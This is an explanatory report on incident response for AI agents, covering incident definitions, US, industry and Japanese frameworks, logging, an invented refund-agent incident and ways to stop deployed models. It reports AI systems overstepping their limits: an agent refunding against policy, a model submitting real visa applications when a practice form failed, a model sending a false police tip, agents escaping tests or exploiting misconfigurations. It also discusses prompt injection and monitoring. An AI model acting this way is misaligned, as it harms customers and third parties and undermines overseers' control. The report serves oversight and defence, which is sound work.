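# Incident response for AI systems as deployment grows

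## What counts as an AI incident, and what is incident response?

AI incident response means noticing when an AI system has caused harm or come close to it, stopping the harm, repairing the damage, telling the people affected and preventing a repeat. The practice grew out of computer security, where organisations have long had teams and written plans for handling break-ins. AI presents these teams with a less familiar problem because a system can cause damage even when nobody has attacked it and every component is running normally.

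Suppose a retailer lets an AI system read complaints, look up orders and issue refunds, under a policy that allows refunds for thirty days after purchase. One week the system starts approving refunds on purchases that are months old. No alarm goes off, because each payment is technically in order, and the customers who got the money have no reason to complain. Amazon's cloud business already sells customer-service agents that can process refunds, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026). Digital Today reported that Suja Viswesan, a cybersecurity vice president at IBM, described a real case in which a customer-service agent ignored the refund policy and approved refunds on its own. In the same article, Noe Ramos of the software company Agiloft said autonomous systems sometimes fail quietly and at scale, with small errors adding up over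 time.

The retailer's system is an agent, meaning an AI system that uses tools (here an order database and a payment system) to carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. The retailer is the deployer, the organisation that uses a model or agent in its own product or operations. The developer is the organisation that trained the underlying model and usually controls its weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. Often a third company, the provider, sells the finished agent to the deployer. The Japanese AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) describes an imagined case where this division of labour causes problems. In the middle of the night, a warehouse's planning agent ships an order that nobody at the company wanted. The developer says its model is normal, the provider says the command was unexpected, and the warehouse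 never finds out what went wrong.

An AI incident, in the broad sense, is an event in which an AI system causes harm or breaks a limit that someone has set on it. The refunds do both. A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not, as when a manager happens to look at the queue and cancels the payments before the bank sends them. A hazard is a condition that could lead to an incident, such as a refund tool with no maximum amount, and it may exist for months before anything happens.

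Published definitions differ on where these lines fall. *Name it to tame it*, from the OECD, an intergovernmental body that advises mostly rich countries on economic policy, defines an incident as requiring actual harm: injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. Anything that could plausibly lead to such harm is a hazard, so the cancelled payments and the missing ceiling are both hazards. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) separates the two. It classes a flaw in a system as a hazard, the flaw's exposure to an outside environment as a situation, and the events that follow as either near misses or harm events, both of which count as incidents. Wei and Heim also observed that no definition had won general acceptance as of July 2025. The Japanese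 institute's definition covers behaviour that departs unexpectedly from ethical norms or safety standards and exceeds what an organisation or society will tolerate, with no mention of harm. Two tallies of "AI incidents" may therefore differ severalfold because only one includes close calls. Laws that require companies to report incidents add further, generally narrower, tests.

### Control incidents and cybersecurity incidents

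In October 2026, the US federal standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cyber-defence agency (CISA) defined a kind of incident that had no good name in the older vocabulary. The definition appears in their voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the current US administration's term for advanced AI. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but the agencies say it may also suit deployers.

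A control incident, on this definition, is an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies (which may be implicit), controls or security measures an operator uses to set the limits of the task or maintain human oversight. It doesn't have to harm anyone outside the organisation, so an agent that escapes its test environment but affects nothing else still counts, whereas under the OECD's wording this would be at most a hazard. A control near miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

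That same month, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed a case that closely fits the definition. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the case. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. Between May and August, it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

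The established definition of a cybersecurity incident fits the episode poorly because nobody had hacked anything. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) takes that definition from US federal law. It covers any event that, without legal authorisation, puts information or a computer system at risk of exposure, tampering or loss of access, or is about to do so. It also covers violations, or imminent threats of violation, of law, security policies or acceptable-use policies. The paper's examples, such as ransomware, phishing and stolen administrator credentials, all involve an attacker. A cybersecurity incident is defined by its target, which is a system or its information, whereas a control incident is defined by its source, which is the AI system. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another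 company's server without anyone directing it to.

| Event | Cybersecurity incident? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a developer's model weights | Yes | No |
| An agent ships goods because a report it read contained an attacker's instruction | Yes | No, the action was instructed |
| An agent approves thousands of refunds outside policy, with no fraudster steering it | Usually not | Yes |
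| An agent under test breaks into an outside server on its own | Yes | Yes |

The refund row is based on the agencies' own list of examples, which includes unauthorised financial transactions. A single refund one day past the deadline surely does not make the action "significant". It is unclear how many bad refunds would, and the agencies have left a scale of severity scores to future work.

The row about the shipped goods involves prompt injection, in which an attacker plants a sentence in a web page, an email or a report that the model then treats as a command. This is possible because a language model takes in its operator's instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and has no fully reliable way of telling them apart. Prompt injection caused the night shipment in the Japanese institute's warehouse story. NIST, NSA and CISA consider the resulting action instructed,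 though by the wrong party, so they do not treat prompt injection as the primary cause of a control incident. They say the same of a hidden trigger that someone has deliberately installed in a model.

The exclusion makes sense because the two kinds of incident need different responses. After an injection, the team finds and removes the planted text, blocks whoever wrote it and filters what the agent reads. After an uninstructed action, there is no planted text, so the team has to work out what in the model's training or the task set-up produced the behaviour, and whether other copies would do the same in the same position. Mixing the two in one record would also make it hard to tell how often agents cross limits unprompted.

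One fair objection is that an agent that obeys a stranger's instruction in a report plainly has a defect of its own. The agencies' phrase "primary cause" leaves some room for this, and a team that ends its investigation once it finds the attacker has stopped too early. The team also will not know at the outset which kind of event it faces, so it has to stop the agent before it can classify the event. The AI Safety Institute expects many AI incidents to look like cybersecurity incidents at first, with the AI's role emerging only from later analysis.

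Control incidents are also only part of what AI systems do wrong. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop, divides incidents into those where AI is the object and those where it is the subject. The first class covers attacks on AI, including prompt injection, model theft, and poisoned training data. The second covers harm from the use or failure of AI, including a criminal getting a model's help with a weapon, a model inventing facts, and a chatbot encouraging a user's delusions or self-harm. The chatbot may not have broken any control its operator imposed, but the harm to the user is an AI incident by almost any definition.

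### The response cycle

The procedure for dealing with such events comes from NIST's Special Publication 800-61, a standard reference in computer security. Its third revision, by Nelson and colleagues, starts by separating events from incidents. An event is any observable occurrence involving computing assets, such as a login or a response to a transaction request. An adverse event is one with a negative consequence. Deciding whether an adverse event amounts to an incident often takes further analysis, and these decisions make up most of a response team's daily work.

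The second revision, from 2012, described incident response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity, which fed lessons back into preparation. Nelson and colleagues say they replaced this model because incidents have changed. In 2012 incidents were fairly rare and narrow, and a separate team could usually deal with one in a day or two. Now they are frequent, do far more damage and often take weeks or months to recover from. The new model has six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect form a base of continuous risk management, while Detect, Respond and Recover make up the response itself. Lessons are shared across all six as soon as someone learns them, without waiting for recovery to end.

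NIST, NSA and CISA built on this for AI agents and arranged their ten key practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. At the retailer, preparing means giving the agent access only to what refunds require, deciding in advance who may switch it off, and rehearsing the switch-off. Detecting means watching for signs of trouble, such as a jump in refunds on old orders. Responding means saving the logs, working out what the agent did and cutting its access to the payment system. Recovering means correcting the accounts and checking that the new limits hold before turning the agent back on. Reporting means telling customers, the developer and, when necessary, the government and the public.

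Reporting comes last in the list, but it often has to begin while the other stages are still under way. It is also easy to confuse with response, which is a separate activity. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation from an association of leading AI developers, describes reporting as a formal notification to an authority within a set period after the event. It describes response as the coordinated process of containing, mitigating and recovering from an incident once someone has identified it. This is narrower than the agencies' cycle, which includes detection. The forum warns against assuming that reporting mandates can replace the ability to respond. That seems right, since a company could file every form on time and still have no means of switching its agent off.

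### How AI incidents differ from ordinary computer incidents

Raunak and Cihon asked their workshop whether existing guidance is sufficient and whether AI incidents differ from other incidents. Much of the existing practice carries over. Logs, access restrictions, drills and a clear chain of command help whether the cause is an intruder or an AI agent that handles refunds, and the Japanese institute presents its own framework as an extension of the existing one. AI incidents differ mostly in how they are diagnosed and repaired.

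An AI system can respond differently to the same request, because models generally choose their words with an element of chance and an agent's later steps depend on its earlier ones. The AI Safety Institute lists this low reproducibility among the reasons root causes are hard to find, along with the opacity of the models and their entanglement with data and outside services. If engineers rerun the faulty refund and the agent refuses it, they have learned very little about what went wrong. Brennen (2026) writes in *AI Incident Response Guidebook* that understanding a failure can take weeks. Brennen, who works at In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, therefore recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before it goes into use, covering what to do with the system while the cause is unknown.

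An AI incident may also involve no attacker, as was the case for 95% of the 169 incidents in In-Q-Tel's 2021 analysis. Those incidents date from 1988 to 2021 and came from public media, so the figure predates today's agents and leaves out incidents that companies did not disclose. Still, it shows that a procedure built around expelling an attacker fits the typical case poorly. *AI incident response plans*, advice from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, keeps the traditional step of "eradication" but changes what the team does. Instead of removing malicious software, the team withdraws the AI system itself until tests confirm that it will not cause the same kind of harm again.

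The cause of an AI incident may lie in training that another company did long before. The AI Safety Institute imagines a business whose AI passes wrong instructions to a trading partner because someone had retrained the model on mislabelled data. The base model's developer finds no fault in it, and the firm that retrained it has not kept the logs that would show the error. The victim of an ordinary breach can restore a clean backup, but a backup of this model would have the same fault because the fault is in the weights. The deployer can restrict the agent or replace it, but usually only the developer can retrain the model.

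Copies of a model also share its faults. If a certain phrasing leads one retailer's agent to ignore the thirty-day rule, the same phrasing may well have that effect at any other retailer that runs the same model with similar instructions. Engineers call a fault that appears in many systems at once a correlated failure. Nelson and colleagues point out that a service provider may spot malicious activity sooner than any single client, because it can correlate events across clients, and can then protect the others. A model's developer is in a similar position with faults, provided deployers report what they see.

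Finally, it is often unclear what to shut down. Security teams isolate a laptop, a server or an account, but an agent is a model plus its memory, data sources and outside services. The Japanese institute expects teams to stop the whole system when they cannot tell which part caused the fault. That is tolerable at the refund desk, but in a hospital or a power grid, stopping the system could do more harm than the fault.

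### Limiting harm after prevention has failed

A safety control is any measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. Training a model to follow policy, testing it before release and capping what it can spend are preventive controls. Incident response limits the harm after prevention has failed. Those who argue for investing in it assume that prevention will sometimes fail. Nelson and colleagues say that the only thing an organisation knows about its next incident is that it will happen. Wei and Heim reach a similar conclusion about general-purpose AI, based on normal accident theory, which holds that severe accidents are inevitable over time in sufficiently complex systems. They add that audits before release may miss problems because some capabilities are discovered only after deployment.

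Two intervals largely determine how much harm a response can avert. Time to detect runs from the start of the harmful behaviour until someone recognises it. Time to contain runs from that recognition until the harm stops. If harm accrues at a steady rate *r*, the total is *r* × (time to detect + time to contain). If the refund agent pays out $1,000 an hour in error, the retailer notices after 72 hours, and staff need another two hours to cut it off, the loss is $74,000. Halving the time to contain saves $1,000, while halving the time to detect saves $36,000. For quiet failures of the type Ramos described, stopping the agent faster helps little without better monitoring. Faster containment matters more when an agent trips an alarm at once but nobody has the authority or the means to stop it.

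The formula assumes that harm builds up over time, but some harm happens in a single act. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the department in early October, Hoefer reports, and the police criticised the delay of roughly two months. By then there was no continuing action to contain. Faster detection would have let the police discard the tip sooner, but only a check before sending could have kept it from reaching them. This is a reason to build delay into actions that are hard to undo. If a retailer holds each refund for a day before paying it, staff who detect a problem within that day can still prevent the loss, making it a near miss rather than an incident.

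## What does an AI incident-response function consist of?

An incident-response function works when a warning about one of a company's AI systems reaches someone who can judge it and has the power to act on it. The company needs an inventory of its systems, monitoring, and a way for outsiders to report problems. It also needs on-call staff to triage alerts and reports, sorting them by whether they are real and how urgent they are, and people with the authority to shut a system down. Other staff preserve evidence, look for the cause, handle legal matters, notify the people affected, and decide when the system may run again. These parts depend on one another. For example, if the inventory doesn't list which model each agent runs on, an engineer who finds a fault in one agent cannot tell which others share it.

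Three frameworks cover most of what an AI incident-response function consists of. NIST, NSA and CISA list ten key practices. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) covers day-to-day procedure most fully. It comes from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS. The AI Incident Response System (AI-IRS) from Japan's AI Safety Institute is more abstract, and grades an AI system by how well its operator can observe and control it.

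### Preparation and detection

The first practice NIST, NSA and CISA recommend is to design and implement technical controls. An agent should have access only to the information, systems and tools its task requires, and should use the network through a monitored gateway that, where possible, allows connections only to listed destinations. Its instructions should state the limits of the task. The operator should also write a control policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios in advance, automate its enforcement, and build a quick way to block or terminate an agent. The agencies tell operators to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities, so operators should not rely on a limit that an agent could bypass by finding a badly configured server.

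Their second practice, organisational readiness, covers criteria for recognising an incident, severity levels, drills, channels for third-party reports, and partnerships with outside auditors. A severity level determines who must act and how quickly. The retailer with the refund agent might let an analyst handle a few wrong payments alone but require a call to an executive once customers' bank details are at risk. Until the agencies produce a common scale, each company has to write its own. CoSAI suggests grading incidents by how far the damage could spread, the harm to customers, and the company's regulatory exposure.

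The use of outside auditors is more contentious. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports criticism that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few little-known research organisations to test their models and respond to incidents. The critics ask why the companies don't hire established security firms. Those firms know break-ins well, but investigating an action that a model took without instruction also requires people who can study the model's behaviour, so a large developer probably needs both kinds of expertise.

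The agencies' guidance includes an inventory only as part of established good practice. CoSAI gives it more weight, calling for a complete list of the models in production, each with its owner, data, risks and importance to the business. Saul (2026), who runs the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers with incidents, would add every account, key and delegated permission through which an AI system acts. A team needs this part most urgently, because it can't cut off access it doesn't know about. Saul also advises companies to map data flows, write down how each system tends to fail, and draw up a single decision tree for containment. The tree should show what the team can isolate without breaking production, and the consequences of doing nothing.

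Drills show whether the incident-response function works. CoSAI recommends discussion exercises every quarter, and hands-on drills in which the team practises containment and measures its response times. A readiness questionnaire from SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, asks whether a company has rehearsed two or more severe incidents in the same week. This is a demanding test because a plan that relies on one expert can pass every drill that involves only one incident.

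For detection, the agencies recommend monitoring for unexpected activity, and validating and securing the monitors. Johnson reports that they also caution against relying solely on other AI systems to watch and restrain an agent. Yet Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress in October 2026 that leading developers had come to rely almost solely on AI for this because the volume of data is so large. Following the agencies' advice would therefore require a real change in how these companies work. Monitoring is easier for a deployer with a narrow task. The retailer can compare every refund with the date of the order using a few lines of ordinary software, without AI.

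A company's internal monitoring will miss some harm that people outside can see. CoSAI wants staff reports, user complaints and vendor alerts to feed into the response process. Reports may also come from a stranger whose systems an agent has entered. SANS asks companies to plan for breaches of their own systems too, by deciding whom they would call if a vendor's internal test got in, what they would request, and what they would owe their own customers.

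Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the agencies' guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The criticism has some merit, because the agencies wrote for the organisation that runs the agent, telling it to open a reporting channel and coordinate with affected parties. A company whose systems an agent breaks into needs its own plan, and may not know at first that the intruder is an AI agent.

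### Response, recovery and reporting

Once an alert arrives, the person on call checks that it is real, estimates who and what it affects, and assigns a severity level. The agencies' two practices for the response stage then apply: collecting, retaining and analysing evidence, and mitigating or shutting down the undesired activity. These can conflict. CoSAI recommends making forensic copies before containment, which is sensible if containment means wiping an agent's memory. But revoking an agent's password for the payment system destroys no evidence, and delaying it to copy files lets the losses grow.

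CoSAI also provides an example chart of who decides what. The chart distinguishes the people who do the work from the person accountable for it, and puts an incident commander in charge of the overall response.

| Task | Does the work | Answers for it | Gives advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | AI engineer | Incident commander | None listed |
| Investigate the technical cause | AI engineer | AI engineer | Incident commander |
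| Take a model offline | AI engineer | Incident commander | Legal |
| Communicate with outsiders | Communications | Legal | Incident commander |
| Write the post-mortem report | AI engineer | Incident commander | Legal, communications |

The chart has two weaknesses. It has the team consult lawyers before taking a model offline, which could take hours at night unless the lawyers have approved the likely cases beforehand. It also has no column for an outside developer, although many companies use models they did not train.

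According to Johnson, the agencies call for "shut down policies" that govern when to take a model or test offline. They also want executives more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, once briefed on the risks. This seems right for restarting, but it could make stopping slow. A company would do better to let on-call staff pause an ordinary agent and have executives review the decision afterwards. Wrongly stopping the refund agent would mean an afternoon of slower service for the retailer. Where stopping is dangerous, as in a hospital, the company has to decide how to handle a stop before it puts the system into use.

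The single practice for recovery is to verify and strengthen containment before the agent resumes activity. CoSAI has the team look for the root cause in the data, the model, the infrastructure or the company's policies, then restore service in phases, with closer monitoring and leadership approval. But root causes can be hard to find. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as still nascent, and the analysis has to cover organisational and contextual causes as well as technical ones. A company that requires a full explanation before resuming may wait indefinitely or, more likely, settle for a weak one. A better condition is that the strengthened containment would hold even if the model misbehaved in the same way again.

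The three reporting practices are coordinating with affected parties, notifying government and sharing information publicly. They require lawyers and communications staff as well as engineers, because an early statement may turn out to be wrong, and in some places the law sets a deadline for notifying the authorities. The Frontier Model Forum describes information sharing as a continuous exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. A company can take part without having had an incident.

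### Which practices apply to deployers

The agencies wrote the ten practices mainly for developers and evaluators. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) describes a particular focus on models not yet released or running with reduced safeguards. In its own announcement, the NSA (2026) still strongly encouraged all organisations that use advanced AI to adopt the practices.

The agencies did not sort the ten by who should carry them out. The division below is based on what each party holds and assumes that the deployer rents access to a model running on the developer's computers.

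| Practice | What the deployer can do | What it needs from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical controls | Limit the agent's tools, data, network access and spending | Protection of the weights; training that makes the model respect limits |
| 2. Response readiness | Write severity levels, run drills, open a reporting channel | An emergency contact and agreed response times |
| 3. Monitoring | Watch what the agent does in the deployer's own systems | Warning of patterns across many customers |
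| 4. Securing the monitors | Test its alarms and keep them out of the agent's reach | Assurance that the developer's own monitors work |
| 5. Evidence | Keep prompts, outputs and tool calls | Training records and data on the model's internal workings |
| 6. Shutdown | Stop its own agent | Withdrawal or correction of the model for everyone |
| 7. Checks before resuming | Test the agent under its new limits | Details of what a new model version changes |
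| 8. Affected parties | Tell its customers and partners | Warnings to other deployers |
| 9. Notifying government | Report what happened in its own operations | Facts about the model that an authority may ask for |
| 10. Public information | Publish its own account | An account of the fault in the model |

All ten practices therefore apply to a deployer in some form. The main exception is part of the first, in which the agencies ask operators to watch for channels through which an agent could copy model weights. This doesn't apply to deployers that rent a model, because they don't hold the weights. Deployers that download an open-weight model and run it on their own servers do hold them. They can also retrain the model or return to an earlier copy without asking anyone, but they may have no developer to call when they need an explanation.

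CoSAI divides the work between "providers", meaning model developers, agent developers and the companies that host them, and "consumers", meaning those who build applications and those who use them. Providers are responsible for robust models, safety training, secure infrastructure and standard safeguards. Consumers manage the prompts and the data the model receives, filter its output, monitor compliance and detect incidents. Detection is demanding because a deployer can detect only what appears in its own records. This division sets no terms for how providers help consumers, such as how fast a provider must respond or which records it must hand over, so a deployer has to get those terms into its contract.

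### Where the frameworks agree and what they leave out

All three frameworks build on NIST's guidance for computer security. CoSAI and the AI Safety Institute still organise much of the work by the older four-phase cycle, but this does little harm because the tasks within the phases are largely the same. Under all three frameworks, an operator must be able to see what a system is doing and should be able to cut off part of it without stopping the whole.

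The AI Safety Institute makes observability and controllability the core of AI-IRS. Observability is the extent to which an operator can follow a system's reasons, internal state and data flows in real time, and it corresponds to detection and analysis. Controllability is the extent to which the operator can limit the effects of the system's behaviour, and it corresponds to containment, eradication and recovery. Ideally, an operator has both. The institute calls having neither an "unmanaged situation". A retailer that can see its refund agent's bad refunds but cannot block them has limited control. If it can switch the agent off but cannot see why the refunds happened, it has limited observation and will probably stop more than it needs to.

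This helps in deciding what to buy or build first, but it is not a procedure. The two measures leave out preparation and the work after an incident, and the institute defers detailed instructions to later guides. Its definition of an incident-response "posture" adds a practical test. A company has one only if its preparations actually operate and it can explain its decisions afterwards, so an organisation chart alone is not enough.

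The American agencies and CoSAI leave almost opposite gaps. The agencies focus on uninstructed actions and set aside prompt injection as a primary cause. CoSAI's six detailed sample playbooks, which list the steps for responding to particular types of incident, all concern attacks, from poisoned training data to stolen cloud credentials. Its list of incident types does include unexpected actions by an agent, such as closing a curtain when the user says "thanks". But a company whose agent starts paying out refunds without instruction will find only a definition of the problem in the agencies' document, and will have to write its own playbook.

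The frameworks also differ on how much of the response AI should handle. The AI Safety Institute describes an "AI as an Incident Judge" that would infer causes and decide how to limit the damage. CoSAI recommends using AI to gather and summarise evidence, but warns that attackers can also target the analysis tools, and suggests running them in isolation. The SANS questionnaire asks what a company would do if its model provider refused to process its evidence in the middle of an incident. Evidence from a break-in may contain malicious code, which a model's safeguards could well reject. A team that depends on AI for analysis should have a second model ready, and people who can read the logs without AI.

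### What a company must log

Rerunning an agent may not reproduce what it did, so investigators depend on what the company kept at the time. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) identifies three kinds of information that help them: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. The paper argues that existing reporting processes are insufficient for understanding agent incidents, and recommends what developers and deployers should keep and make available to investigators on request.

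The activity log needs an entry for every step the agent takes. For incident response, the most useful fields on CoSAI's list are the time, the account that acted, the full prompt and response, the model version, any documents the system retrieved, and every tool call. A session identifier links entries from different services. CoSAI also wants companies to keep past versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions a deployer gives the model. Otherwise an investigator may read today's instructions and assume the agent had the same ones last week.

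Suppose the agent has refunded a fifty-day-old purchase. If the log shows that the order database returned the wrong date, the fault is in the data. If the date was right but the thirty-day rule was missing from the system prompt, somebody at the retailer made a mistake. If the model had both the date and the rule and approved the refund anyway, the fault is in the model's behaviour, and the developer needs to know. These cases look the same in a log that records only the final payment. Asking the agent to explain the refund won't settle which one occurred, because its answer is newly generated text that may not match what produced the action.

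Documentation and information about tools show what the agent could have done: which permissions it held, which safeguards were on, and what the refund tool would accept. CoSAI also advises keeping the logs of outside components, such as web servers and databases. The company can check the agent's own log against these, and should store that log where the agent cannot alter it.

Keeping every log creates privacy and storage problems. Prompts to a customer-service agent are full of names, addresses and complaints, so CoSAI calls for privacy controls on them. Because storage is limited, it also advises companies to decide what to retain when they design the system. Failures that go unnoticed make that decision harder. If the retailer deletes its logs after one month and a fault takes three months to discover, the evidence of how it began will be gone.

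### An invented incident from alert to resumption

Suppose the retailer now has a response function, and its agent runs on a model rented from a developer. About 830 customers a day ask for refunds on purchases more than thirty days old, and the agent should refuse them all. An alarm sounds if more than ten of these refunds go through in an hour.

At 2 p.m. on a Tuesday, the alarm's count reaches eleven. The analyst on call first confirms that no manager has approved a goodwill offer, which means the alert is real. The loss is growing, but nobody is in physical danger, and the severity scale lets the analyst act alone in such cases. She revokes the agent's access to the payment system, copies the logs and calls the incident commander. The agent keeps answering questions, while refund requests go to human staff.

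An engineer then searches the logs and finds 412 earlier cases, the first just after 2 a.m. the previous Thursday. At an average of $60 each, the retailer has lost $24,720. The bad refunds had averaged about three an hour for five and a half days, well below the alarm's threshold. The model version in the log also changed at 2 a.m. that Thursday. The retailer had set its agent to use whatever version the developer currently recommended, and the developer had just released a new one.

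To test whether the new version is responsible, the engineer disconnects the refund tool and replays 200 recorded requests for late refunds. The new version approves 18 of them, or 9%, which roughly matches the losses. The previous version, still available from the developer, approves none. This points strongly to the update, but the retailer cannot see what in it caused the change. The retailer sends the developer the version numbers, the times and the 18 failed tests, with customers' names removed.

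The developer, unlike the retailer, can compare how it trained the two versions, and it finds that the new one had learned to favour answers that closed a complaint in a single conversation. It can also check for the same behaviour among its other customers, and finds it at three, none of which had noticed. Only the developer can warn them all, withdraw the version or retrain it. But it probably would not have found the problem on its own, because each refund looked like a valid request to a customer's tool, and the order dates that showed the refunds were wrong were in the retailer's database.

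Meanwhile, the retailer's lawyers advise against reclaiming money from customers who requested refunds in good faith, and check whether any law requires the retailer to report the incident. Communications staff draft an answer for customers who ask why some people got late refunds and others did not.

The retailer could go back to the older version, which had no failures in 200 tests, but that version might still issue some bad refunds. When *n* independent trials produce no failures, a standard rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the true failure rate at about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 200 tests, that is 1.5%, or up to about twelve bad refunds a day. The engineer therefore stops relying on the model's judgement to enforce the limit and changes the refund tool to reject any order older than thirty days unless a member of staff has entered an approval code.

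The incident commander sets three conditions for restarting the agent. The new check must block every late refund in a test, the agent must stay on the older version until the retailer has tested a replacement, and a new alarm must sound at the first late refund without a code. The team meets all three on Friday, and an executive approves the restart. For a week the agent handles a tenth of refund requests, with staff reviewing each one, before it returns to full service. The team holds its review meeting within the one to two weeks that CoSAI recommends. The main finding is that the hourly alarm measured the wrong thing, and that a daily count with the same threshold of ten would have caught the fault on Thursday.

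### Gaps in current practice

The invented retailer is probably better prepared than many real companies. In May 2026, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants from government, industry, universities and elsewhere. *Workshop on AI Incident Management* (Internal Report 8621), published that November, lists the work still to do, which includes updating Special Publication 800-61 and exploring new resources to help model developers prepare. It also lists monitoring and evidence collection, sharing incident information, and clearer responsibilities among developers, deployers and users.

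The guide needs updating partly because of its scope. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, told the workshop that it covers cybersecurity incidents, which leaves out cases such as an agent issuing refunds unprompted. The unclear responsibilities may be the more serious gap, because better guidance for each company separately will not make a developer respond when a deployer calls. However, the report collects participants' opinions and does not measure how often such failures occur.

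There is little evidence on how many organisations have a response function for AI. In an abstract for the workshop, which NIST (2026) published, Saul states that organisations are deploying AI systems faster than they are updating their response plans, but gives no figures. Saul's team sees many incidents, but mostly those of Amazon's customers. The AI Safety Institute cites a 2024 survey in which few small and medium-sized Japanese companies had set up emergency procedures for security incidents of any kind. The share prepared for AI incidents is probably lower still, because companies without a plan for an ordinary break-in are unlikely to have one for an AI agent.

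## How can a model or agent already in use be stopped or corrected?

The retailer in the invented case stopped its refund agent by cutting off its access to one payment system. The developer of the underlying model could do much more, such as withdrawing the faulty version from every customer at once. A deployment correction is a change like this to a model's availability, features or users, made after release to reduce harm. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) sorted these corrections into five categories in *Deployment corrections*. They wrote for developers that keep a model on servers they control and give customers access through an API, an interface that passes requests from the customer's software to the model.

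User restrictions block particular people or groups, or admit only those on an approved list. Access limits cap the number of prompts, tool calls, users or applications. Capability restrictions switch off or weaken a feature, for example by filtering the model's outputs or stopping customers from retraining it. Use restrictions ban the model from work where a failure would do serious harm, or block its access to outside tools. Shutdown ranges from taking the model off the market to deleting it and cutting the power to its servers.

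O'Brien and colleagues expected developers to combine these measures. In one of their examples, someone uses a model to design a dangerous pathogen. The developer keeps the model running for a short list of safety-critical customers and moves everyone else to the previous generation until it has a fix. They treat going back to an earlier version as a fallback for customers, not as a separate category. It should now have its own category because it is often the fastest way to remove a fault introduced by an update.

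### What has changed since 2023

The biggest change is the spread of agents. The 2023 list already included limits on a model's autonomy and tools, but an agent today may have its own accounts and may leave work pending in other companies' systems. Stopping the model doesn't cancel a payment already scheduled with a bank. The response team therefore needs to revoke the agent's credentials (the passwords and keys it uses), cut its network access, and halt its queued tasks.

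Each of these has a limitation. Some systems issue temporary access tokens that keep working until they expire, even after someone cancels the password used to obtain them. Cutting the network connection may also cut off the monitoring that shows what the agent is doing. The team can halt queued tasks only if it knows where the queues are. It has one place to check if the retailer holds refunds for a day before paying them, but three if an agent has scheduled emails, orders and deliveries through three different suppliers.

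Filters used to just refuse requests, but Anthropic now reruns many blocked requests to its Claude Fable model on a weaker model and tells the user. Its own apps do this by default, but companies that use the API have to set it up themselves. If they haven't, the request stays blocked, which may break an automated process.

The table lists the main actions, from mildest to most drastic, followed by the three for agents. The speeds are rough estimates for an organisation that has prepared the action in advance.

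| Action | Speed | Who can take it | Legitimate use it interrupts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block users | Minutes, if the accounts are known | Developer or deployer | Innocent people inside a broad block | Restore the accounts |
| Limit the rate of use | Minutes | Developer or deployer | Heavy users, including most agents | Raise the cap |
| Remove or filter a feature | Minutes for a switch, days or weeks for a new filter | Developer; deployer for its own tools | Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | Switch the feature on or loosen the filter |
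| Bar a use | Days or longer, because customers need notice | Developer, through its terms; deployer, through its own policy | Everyone working in the barred field | Change the terms |
| Revert to an earlier version | Minutes for one deployer, about a day for a very large service | Developer; deployer, if the old version is still on offer | Work that relies on the new version's abilities | Release a corrected version |
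| Withdraw the model | Hours | Developer or cloud host, sometimes on a government's order | Everything that depends on the model | Restore access, often in stages |
| Revoke an agent's credentials | Minutes, longer for some tokens | Deployer, or the owner of the connected service | Other tasks that use the same account | Issue new credentials |
| Cut an agent's network access | Minutes | Whoever runs the agent's computers | All of the agent's online work | Reopen connections one at a time |
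| Halt queued tasks | Minutes, if the queue is known | Deployer, or the service holding the queue | Valid tasks in the same queue | Check the tasks and release the valid ones |

It is sometimes better to start with a stronger action than the mildest one available. Suppose the refund agent makes 60 refunds an hour, three of them wrong. A cap of 30 an hour would roughly halve the loss, but it would also keep honest customers waiting. Revoking the agent's access to payments would end the loss at once and still let it answer questions. Rate limits make more sense where the harm comes from volume, as in the mass production of misinformation, an example given by O'Brien and colleagues. They don't prevent harm done in a single act, such as one answer containing the design of a pathogen, which only an automatic filter can stop in time.

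### Customers who depend on the model

O'Brien and colleagues thought developers might avoid the more drastic actions because they harm people who have done nothing wrong. They noted that Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta took down Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days. Neither had been available long enough for anybody to build much on it. A company might hesitate far longer to withdraw a model that runs inside thousands of other products, especially if a less careful competitor is ready to take its customers.

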